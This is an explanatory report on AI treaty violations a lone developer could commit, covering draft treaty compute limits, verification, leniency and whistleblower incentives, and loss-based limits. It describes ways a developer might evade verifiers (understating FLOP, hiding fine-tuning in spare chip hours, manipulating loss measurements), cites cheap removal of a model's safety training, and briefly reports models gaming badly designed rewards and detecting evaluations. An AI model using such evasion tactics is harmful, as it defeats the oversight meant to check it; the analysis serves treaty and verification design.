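# AI treaty breaches a single developer could commit without outside collaborators

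## What a developer can do alone, and which treaty rules it would break

A single-developer breach of an AI treaty is a violation that one developer, meaning a company or institute that trains AI models, can commit without any other organisation knowingly helping. The developer uses its own staff and models, and chips it already owns. These breaches need separate treatment because many of the usual ways of catching a rule-breaker depend on an outsider, such as a supplier who notices an odd order or a partner who decides to talk.

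As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had joined several governments in signing the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of commitments with no treaty force. Any account of breaking an AI treaty therefore relies on draft treaties and on research into how a verifier (the body or state that checks compliance) might work.

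### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data and picks up general abilities. All later training of the same model is post-training. One form is fine-tuning, which is done to change what the model can or will do. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, and it does not change the weights.

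Training and inference both need specialised chips, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. "Compute" means the capacity of those chips and, loosely, the chips themselves. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. People write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

A cluster that runs a model to answer customers' questions during the day can use the same chips to fine-tune a model overnight, and the building looks the same from the outside.

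### A draft treaty with numbers in it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty article by article, with commentary. They think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could end in human extinction. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they call their numerical limits best guesses. The draft is still a good running example because its rules are specific enough to show what breaking them would take.

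Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body receives declarations and coordinates inspections, and the two leading states also run their own verification efforts.

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report to the technical body in advance and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to be reported. The 10^24 ceiling is low by industry standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

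Post-training has a tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP. The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which may be the most important rule in the text for an established developer. The developer could keep running its existing models, but no further training run on them could exceed a tenth of the compute the draft allows for a new model. Scher and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights of many large models are already public. Nobody can stop people from using those models, though a state might stop large modifications.

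Limits on FLOP alone would erode because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, with the amount needed falling about threefold each year by an estimate the draft cites. Article VIII therefore restricts capability research, meaning work on algorithms, data or methods intended to make models more capable. It covers training improvements that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically cut the compute they need, as well as the design of better AI chips. The technical body classifies restricted research as either "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited".

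Articles V and VII cover declarations. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared to the technical body. States file a register of the chips in these clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start and update it at least every 90 days. The technical body can also require whoever operates a cluster to declare what its chips are running, and can rerun some of those workloads to check the declarations.

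Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence, but no article governs what a company does in-house with a less capable model. Scher and colleagues write that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They think such controls would become necessary once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, or one that could substantially automate AI development. They judged that inference was not yet an obvious danger of this kind, but that judgement concerned the models of August 2025 and is now dated.

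*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among its sample rules a "halt", which bars a developer from further developing a model, or deploying it on a large scale, while it would pose unmanageable security risks. The paper counts unsafe use in research and development among the non-public deployments that a check of public products would miss. A treaty with such a halt would cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, even if the model is never released to the public.

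### Who has to know?

A breach counts as a single-developer breach if the developer can commit it without the knowing help of any other organisation.

A company could fine-tune a model past the cap on its own chips without outside collaborators. The electricity supplier, the chip maker that delivered the hardware two years earlier, and a contractor that may have sold it some of the data all contributed, but they don't count as collaborators because they don't know about the breach. The company probably couldn't obtain 20,000 new unregistered chips alone. The draft treaty has the technical body coordinate the tracking of every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, so someone at the manufacturer or the shipping firm would probably have to falsify a record.

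Rented chips are a borderline case. A cloud provider that believes it is hosting permitted work is not a knowing collaborator, so the breach still counts as one the developer commits alone. But the provider keeps its own records and may have a duty to report. The breaches in the rest of this report therefore use only chips the developer owns.

The test counts organisations, not individuals. Many of the developer's employees may know about the breach, which is why the draft protects those who report one. Some legal systems offer leniency, a reduced punishment, to a violator that reports itself and its partners, but a developer acting alone has no partners to report.

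Only states are parties to the draft treaty, so a company cannot breach it. Article IV obliges each state to stay within the limits and not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed them. A company that exceeded them would break whatever national law implements that duty. American chemical firms are in a similar position under the statute Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Below, "breach" means either a state's violation of the treaty or a company's violation of the national law.

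A developer may hide the breach from its home state, whose regulators and police will side with the verifier once they suspect something. Or the state may know about the breach and ignore it. The developer still needs no help to commit the breach, but the verifier now has to get past a government. If officials actively help, for example by warning the company that inspectors are coming, the state becomes a collaborator and the breach is no longer a single-developer one.

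Research on verification has mostly focused on hostile governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that well-resourced states are the ones trying to evade the rules, and it leaves domestic regulation and less capable adversaries to future work. Its doubts about a given method may therefore be too pessimistic when a company is hiding from its own government, because the company has no intelligence service and cannot keep the police out.

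It is harder for other countries to tell the two situations apart. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to do this. A government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before an international verifier does, so a government that reports the company is probably innocent and one that stays silent may be complicit. This works for large and lengthy violations, but a government that honestly missed a short fine-tuning run would look guilty.

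### Four breaches

A developer would commit prohibited fine-tuning by taking a model it already has and training it further than the treaty allows, or for a purpose the treaty forbids. Under the draft, using more than 10^23 FLOP would be a breach, as would using more than 10^22 FLOP without approval.

In hidden capability research, staff keep looking for better algorithms, data or training methods after the treaty has banned such work. This mainly produces knowledge, which may be useful long before anyone trains a large model with it.

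Banned internal deployment means using a model within the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, while a halt is in force. No customer sees the model, and its weights need not change.

In misreported training, the verifier knows about a training run, but the developer gives false details about it, such as a FLOP total below the true figure or a description that leaves out a forbidden technique.

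### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four goals, which between them cover every way of breaking a rule on large-scale use of compute:

1. Declared uses are accurate: the developer really ran what it reported.
2. Declared uses comply: what it reported is within the rules.
3. Declared clusters have no undeclared uses.
4. No hidden clusters exist.

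The second goal matters even though few violators would report their own violation. A developer might openly declare a deployment and hope that nobody notices a missing approval, or hand over its real training data with forbidden biological sequences somewhere in it. For the third goal, the verifier relies on compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of a data centre add up to all the work its chips did.

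Each of the four breaches can take more than one form, depending on what the developer tells the verifier. The entries below are illustrations.

| Breach | The declaration is false | The declaration is true, but the use breaks a rule | There is no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited fine-tuning | The log shows inference for customers | The reported training data contain forbidden material | The run fills idle hours and appears in no log |
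| Hidden capability research | The log shows routine testing | An approved run contains a technique that is not on the list | Small experiments appear in no log |
| Banned internal deployment | The log names an older, permitted model | The reported use lacks a required approval | Staff use the model on spare chips |
| Misreported training | The report understates the FLOP or conceals a method | Does not arise | The report omits part of the run |

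The columns correspond to the first three goals. Hidden clusters have no column because a developer usually needs outsiders' knowing help to build one, at least once the verifier tracks new chips. During the first 120 days, however, a developer could act alone by leaving some of the chips it already owns off the list it gives its government. It would have to keep those chips somewhere, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, with smaller sites progressively harder to find. The four breaches take place in a building already on the verifier's register, so they don't need a hidden site.

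Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose whichever goal it is least likely to be caught pursuing, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Against a developer acting alone, an excellent search for secret data centres would do little to make up for poor accounting inside the known ones.

### A reference cluster

Later sections need a standard developer to do arithmetic with. Let it own 100,000 H100s in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in the number format they use for counting. Real workloads get only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At about 40 per cent, each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, and the cluster as a whole does:

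- 4×10^19 FLOP per second
- about 3.5×10^24 FLOP per day
- about 1.3×10^27 FLOP per year

This is large but not exotic. Baker and colleagues describe frontier development as already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

Such a cluster would reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over four minutes, its post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes, and its outright ban at 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Somebody with 16 H100s, the most allowed outside declared facilities, would need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, according to the draft's own somewhat more optimistic estimate. The limit on undeclared chips therefore considerably constrains developers outside declared facilities, but preventing a prohibited run on a declared cluster depends on checking what its chips do.

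That checking has mostly been designed for larger uses of compute. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to uses on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Even the smallest such use, 2,000 chips for two months, comes to about 4×10^24 FLOP, or forty times the draft's post-training cap. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. A run at the cap, 10^23 FLOP, is less than 0.01 per cent of what the reference cluster does in a year.

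## Why leniency for firms fails when there is only one violator

Competition authorities often uncover cartels (groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or share out customers) by offering leniency to the first member that confesses and reports the others. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, give leniency much of the credit for the wave of successful cartel cases around the turn of the century. American antitrust fines in 1999 exceeded the total for the previous hundred years.

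An AI treaty could offer similar leniency, and it might work quite well against developers that broke the treaty together, but a lone developer has no partner who might report it first.

### How leniency works against cartels

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department introduced leniency in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993. The current rules are in section 7-3.000 of the department's manual for prosecutors. Leniency covers only criminal conspiracies under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which in practice means fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up markets.

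A company that finds signs of such a conspiracy in its own files first asks for a marker, which holds its place at the front of the queue. To get one, it has to identify itself and its industry, and describe in general terms what it found. While it holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. It then has to confess as a company (isolated confessions by a few executives don't count), cooperate fully and do its best to compensate the victims. The Division gives it a conditional letter first and a final one later, normally after the prosecutions of everybody else are over.

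In return, the company faces no criminal charge. If it came forward before the Division had heard about the conspiracy from anyone, its current directors and employees also avoid charges, as long as they cooperate. A company that comes forward later can get leniency only if it is the first to qualify and the Division doesn't yet have the evidence to convict it. The Division then decides whether to protect the company's staff as well.

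A company that reports second gains far less than one that reports first. The Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008, since replaced) warned companies that they were racing their partners, and possibly their own employees, to report, and that some had lost by hours. *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025) gives the example of two American chicken producers. Tyson disclosed early and received leniency credit, while Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million.

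### A company cannot conspire with itself

A lone developer would fail the Division's leniency test for two reasons. It has not conspired with anyone, and it is always the leader or originator of the illegal activity, which an applicant must clearly not be.

Large developers often consist of several legal companies, but American antitrust law would not treat the subsidiary that owns the chips and the subsidiary that trains the models as two conspirators, each able to report the other. It has ruled this out since a 1984 case about steel tubing.

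Copperweld, a manufacturer, bought Regal Tube in 1972. David Grohne, who had run Regal, set up a rival firm, and Copperweld sent a warning letter to Yoder, the company due to supply the rival's tubing mill. Yoder backed out two days later, and the rival opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, but that Yoder had not joined them. After the automatic tripling in antitrust cases, the damages came to about $7.5 million.

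The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). It held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, so an agreement between them doesn't unite parties that had been pursuing separate ends. The Court took the same view of officers of a single firm, who "are not separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". It didn't decide whether the rule applies when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary.

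The Court conceded that this leaves a gap in the law, since one big firm can restrain trade as badly as two smaller ones acting together. It thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, because judges who scrutinised every move by a single firm would discourage vigorous competition. That reason doesn't apply to an AI treaty, because a fine-tuning run over the cap is as dangerous when one company does it as when two do. A treaty would therefore ban it either way, and its drafters could also delete the word "conspiracy" from the leniency rule. But redrafting the rule wouldn't give a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary different interests, so the subsidiary would still gain nothing by reporting to the verifier before its parent did.

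### What silence costs

Suppose two firms have broken a rule together. Each faces a fine F of 100 if the authority finds out, and the authority has a 10 per cent chance p of finding out through its own work. Each firm also thinks there is some chance q that the other will confess first. A firm that stays silent can expect to pay

[q + (1 − q)p]F

The first term is the chance that the partner confesses, and the second is the chance that the partner keeps quiet but the authority catches the violators anyway. At q = 0.3 the sum is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the expected penalty for staying silent is 37. A lone violator has no partner, so q is zero and the expected penalty falls to pF, which is 10. The authority is equally good at detection in both cases, so the difference of 27 comes entirely from the risk that the partner will confess.

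Even with full leniency, a firm that confesses gives up the profits of the breach and has to compensate victims. Suppose this costs it 25. A lone violator stays silent, because its expected fine is only 10. A cartel member confesses once it puts q, the chance that its partner will confess, above about 17 per cent. Its partner reasons the same way, so each firm's suspicion gives the other a reason to be suspicious, and q tends to keep rising once it starts. To make silence cost a lone violator 37, the authority would have to raise its own chance of detecting the breach to 37 per cent or raise the fine to 370.

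This simple calculation probably overstates how well leniency works. Aubert and colleagues model two firms that deal with each other indefinitely, so a firm that reports its partner also loses all future cartel profits. In their model, a reduced fine breaks up a cartel only when pF is already large, and such a cartel is fragile even without leniency. Detection by the authority therefore matters even against cartels.

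### A discount for confessing alone

A verifier can still offer a lone violator a lower fine for turning itself in. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a fine s on each violator it finds. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays a smaller fine r. A violator therefore reports only if r is no higher than ps, the expected fine for keeping quiet.

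With the numbers above (s and F are the same fine), the reduced fine can be at most 10, so even halving the fine would persuade nobody to come forward.

Full amnesty creates the opposite problem. Potential violators know about the discount in advance, so they break the rule if the benefit is at least as large as the smaller of r and ps. With r at 10, a developer that would gain 8 from a breach obeys the rule, and one that would gain 15 breaks it, reports itself and pays 10, which is the same deterrence as with no discount. With r at zero, both developers break the rule and report it, so the ban in effect only requires them to report their breaches.

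Cartel leniency can offer full amnesty because only one member receives it and the others are still fined. If two firms each face a fine of 100 and one confesses, the authority still collects 100 from the other, and neither firm knows beforehand which of them will avoid the fine.

For AI, amnesty on easy terms would be most dangerous for hidden capability research, because a developer that confesses to six months of forbidden research still knows what it learned. By contrast, a developer loses much of what it gained if it has to delete an illegally fine-tuned model.

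Kaplow and Shavell favour lower penalties for violators who report themselves, mainly because this saves the money that would be spent investigating them. They note an exception for police watching a road for speeding, who need about as many officers whether or not a few drivers report themselves in advance. Inspectors stationed at a data centre are in much the same position. The better argument for leniency in AI cases is in a footnote, which says that an early report of a toxic spill helps people limit the damage. Similarly, a verifier that hears about a dangerous model in the first week can do much more about it than one that hears a year later.

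They also consider why so many violators never report. Often the discount is too small. Some violators underestimate the penalty or don't realise that they have broken a rule. Others know from their own circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them. This last group is the problem for an AI treaty, because the verifier has to set r for developers in general. If the average chance of detection is 10 per cent, it will set r at about 10. A developer that has hidden its run well, and puts its own chance of detection at 2 per cent, faces an expected fine of only 2, so it won't report. The discount would mostly attract violators that the verifier had a fair chance of catching anyway.

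### Voluntary self-disclosure in practice

American prosecutors already make such offers to companies that broke the law alone, through voluntary self-disclosure policies. In 2022 the Justice Department told each of its components to write a formal policy rewarding self-disclosure, according to PYMNTS's *The Department's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policy Changes*. These policies are separate from the department's cartel leniency, which its *Leniency Policy* page describes as tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, with its own requirements and benefits.

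Under the policy of the department's Criminal Division, as Krotoski and Sidhu describe it, a company can expect prosecutors not to charge it if it discloses an offence promptly, cooperates and fixes what went wrong. If an employee has complained internally, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the complaint, even if the employee has already gone to the government. Cartel leniency is stricter, because a tip from any source rules out its most generous form.

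These rules work without a second company, because a company has reason to report if the government may find out anyway, through its own investigators or through that employee. But a decision not to prosecute is close to full amnesty, so on Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning it preserves deterrence only if the company loses something else by reporting, such as the profits of the offence.

Environmental law relies more on punishing violators who stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell cite the American statute on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. If an AI law added a second fine of 100 for not reporting a breach, a silent developer would face an expected fine of 20 (10 per cent of 200), and the verifier could charge 20 to those who confess. But the second fine, like the first, applies only if somebody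 discovers the breach, so if p is zero, no fine of any size gives the developer a reason to come forward.

### Moving the race inside the company

The Supreme Court could treat a firm's officers as one actor because it was considering competition. Once some of those officers face prison, their interests differ from the firm's.

The Antitrust Division uses this through individual leniency. A guilty employee can report the conspiracy without the company and avoid charges, provided nobody has already told the Division about it and the employee did not lead it or coerce others into it. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a legal handbook chapter, describes the resulting friction between a company and its culpable staff as intentional. The employee's report also takes away the company's best chance of leniency, so management has to worry about everyone who knows.

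Individual leniency currently covers only the same kinds of conspiracy as corporate leniency, so an engineer at a lone developer could not use it. A law implementing an AI treaty could drop that condition, but it would also have to make individuals criminally liable, because people who face no charge don't need leniency. The Division typically seeks prison terms for convicted individuals, and the Justice Department considers them its most effective deterrent.

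When employees know about a breach, q returns to the formula as the chance that at least one of them reports it. Suppose fifty people know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is then about 39 per cent, which raises the developer's expected penalty for staying silent from 10 to about 46. The 1 per cent is invented, and a developer would pick its fifty people for their discretion. On these numbers, though, the discount for self-reporting also works better, because the verifier could charge a developer that confesses up to 46 and still expect it to come forward.

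Leniency does nothing for an employee who knows about the breach but has done nothing wrong, such as a technician who notices the chips running hot at three in the morning. Aubert and colleagues propose paying such employees to come forward. Suppose the authority offers a bounty B to any employee who brings evidence, and n employees have some. To keep them all quiet, the firm has to match the offer for each of them, paying nB in total, even if the authority would pay only the first to come forward.

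With fifty informed employees, a bounty of 1 raises the developer's expected cost of a breach from 10 to 60. A bounty of 2 would raise it to 110, more than the fine of 100, so the developer would do better to let the employees talk. The verifier risks paying 2 to get this effect. The bounty would still not stop a developer that values the breach at more than 100, as a company that expects a decisive lead in AI might well do.

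Part of Aubert and colleagues' case for bounties depends on there being a cartel. In their model, corporate leniency strengthens a bounty because a firm that betrays its partners can confess and avoid paying its employees to stay silent. A lone developer has no partners to betray, so leniency doesn't strengthen the bounty in this way. The bounty still makes the offence less profitable, because the developer has to pay hush money.

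Some experimental evidence favors rewards over reduced fines. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which leniency deterred some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, whereas participants who could earn a reward reported their cartels systematically. They were reporting fellow cartel members, though, which differs from reporting an employer.

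### The antitrust rewards of 2025

In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering individuals up to 30 per cent of any criminal fine that results from their antitrust tips. The scheme covers agreements between firms to fix prices, rig bids or allocate markets, and other federal crimes that distort competition, so it doesn't strictly require a second firm. According to Krotoski and Sidhu, the tip must be voluntary and original and must lead to penalties of at least $1 million. Employees who took part in the offence can still qualify unless they led it or coerced others. Krotoski and Sidhu warn companies that their own employees may report to the department before they do.

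The department borrowed the US Postal Service's existing power to reward information about violations of the postal laws, so the scheme needed no new law from Congress. The offence does have to affect the Postal Service in some way, but this requirement has proved easy to meet. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced a $1 million award in January 2026, out of a $3.28 million fine on EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the case qualified because some of the documents in the alleged bid-rigging scheme had gone through the post.

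If an employee's reward for reporting a breach comes out of the fine, the employee gets nothing when the developer's home state knows about the breach and declines to punish it. An international reward scheme for an AI treaty would therefore need its own funding.

### How a company can respond

A firm can counter a bounty for whistleblowers by paying employees to stay silent, and the payment needn't look like a bribe. Aubert and colleagues show that the firm can match the bounty in instalments, with a bonus that an employee receives each year for as long as nobody talks. If employees value next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, an annual bonus of $50,000 offsets a bounty of $1 million. Giving employees shares that would collapse in value if the breach came out would have a similar effect, without anybody having to mention silence.

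However, a firm has to pay the whole amount at once to an employee who leaves with evidence, so in this model firms with something to hide keep informed staff longer than they otherwise would. This should be expensive in AI, where researchers often change employers. But informants also have to subtract the value of the career they expect to lose from the bounty, and for a well-paid researcher that loss may be most of the bounty.

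Companies can also try to look innocent. In one version of the model, a firm makes an investment that only makes sense for a firm competing lawfully, so that its employees don't start looking for evidence. A developer could keep a visible programme of approved research running for the same reason. Rewards counter this by giving employees a motive to look for evidence and keep what they find.

Rewards can also attract mistaken reports. Aubert and colleagues consider firms that talk to each other for legitimate reasons and might then falsely report collusion to collect a reward. They propose a fine for reports that the prosecution cannot confirm. They find that a workable combination of reward and fine exists as long as the authority's two error rates (taking innocent conduct for guilty, and guilty for innocent) add up to less than 100 per cent, the total that guessing would produce. A verifier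 should be able to meet that condition for a large training run. Telling permitted research from prohibited research may be much closer to guesswork, and a fine for unconfirmed reports would deter honest employees as well as opportunists.

The developer's cheapest response may be to tell fewer people. Aubert and colleagues expect firms to restrict information even when this makes them less productive, because each additional person who knows is another person to pay. If five employees know instead of fifty, the bounty has to be ten times as large to cost the developer the same. How small the group can be depends on the breach.

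## Prohibited fine-tuning of models the developer already has

Prohibited fine-tuning may need the fewest people of the four breaches. The developer already has the model, the chips and staff who routinely do permitted fine-tuning, so a prohibited run looks like ordinary work to most of the company.

### What post-training changes

A model that has only been pretrained can only continue a text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. Post-training adjusts the same weights until the model answers questions, follows instructions, writes working code and refuses certain requests.

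A treaty might ban post-training that improves a model at a wide range of tasks, and a treaty that aims to prevent superintelligence has to limit it. Today this is mostly reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics problems and programming. It produced the "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A treaty might also ban fine-tuning that adds one dangerous ability, for example in the biology of pathogens, or removes the refusals that earlier post-training put in. Such fine-tuning hardly changes the model's general capability, so it matters more to a treaty about misuse than to one about limiting capability.

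### How much compute it takes

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published unusually complete figures for its training compute. Its report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek then turned the pretrained V3 into R1, a reasoning model. Its paper in *Nature* in September 2025 put the extra training at about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the V3 total.

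V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3×10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, R1's extra training took about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, though the true number may be lower because chips usually do less useful work per second in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of their time generating attempts. Scher and colleagues give about 4×10^24 FLOP for R1's entire training, which would leave up to 10^24 for the extra part, but they relied on rounded outside estimates from before DeepSeek published the hours. By DeepSeek's own figures, the extra training was close to the draft treaty's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, but it isn't clear whether it was above or below.

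Some post-training takes much more compute than this. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. A run of that size would exceed the cap many times over and be much harder to hide.

Removing safeguards can take very little compute. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of Llama 2 70B, a model whose weights Meta had made public, with one chip and less than $200. At $2 an hour, $200 would rent an H100 for 100 hours, enough for about 1.4×10^20 FLOP.

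On the reference cluster of 100,000 H100s, these amounts work out as follows:

| Training | FLOP | Time on the whole cluster | Time on 1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards for $200 | 1.4×10^20 | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| The draft's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| The draft's post-training cap | 10^23 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| R1's extra training | 1.6×10^23 | 67 minutes | 5 days |

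One per cent of the cluster is 1,000 chips. A developer that serves customers around the world keeps more than that in reserve for busy hours, so it could reach the cap in three days without taking chips from its business.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Since post-training is so hard to see, a treaty might try to limit the pretrained model instead. It could measure the model by perplexity, or equivalently by loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the measure.

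Loss measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, its loss over N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2.5.

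Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities mostly come from better prediction. He expects further, transformative ones once loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until they met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

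OpenAI is not far from that range, as its best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

A loss limit is attractive as a treaty rule because a verifier could check it before reinforcement learning begins. But the limit applies to the pretrained model, so a developer could keep training a model it already has indefinitely without getting any closer to the limit. On the day of the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that it seemed to leave all post-training unrestricted. Davidmanheim agreed that a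 limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied with data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. He set the loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the values:

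| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. For scale, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November 2026 was about 7 points ahead of its best public one, Claude Fable 5.2. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

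OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their loss figures can't be compared. The capability scores also come from different test settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out. The different settings could account for a few points, but probably not for 22, and the pattern appears separately within each company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time must have come from post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining has improved quickly again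 in 2026, so a loss limit would now catch some things that it would have missed in 2025.

Kaplan's data don't show that these gains took little compute, since OpenAI has not published the compute used for o1 and o3. The evidence on compute comes from DeepSeek. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that a developer with a good pretrained model could make it much more capable with a training run at or not far above the draft's cap.

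A developer acting alone could also cheat on loss measurements quite easily. Small changes late in pretraining, or a mismatch between the test text and the text the model was trained on, can raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Customers and most employees don't care about the loss figure, so they wouldn't complain.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. He treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

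He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability scores would show the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but would not detect a fine-tuned copy that the developer never submits for testing.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Many AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that compute-based laws are mostly based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable models.

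On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that these totals include post-training. Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data.

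A law whose only threshold is 10^26 FLOP therefore does not cover some of the models it was meant to regulate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and that it expects this threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, so it would probably still cover any of these models if a developer trained it from scratch.

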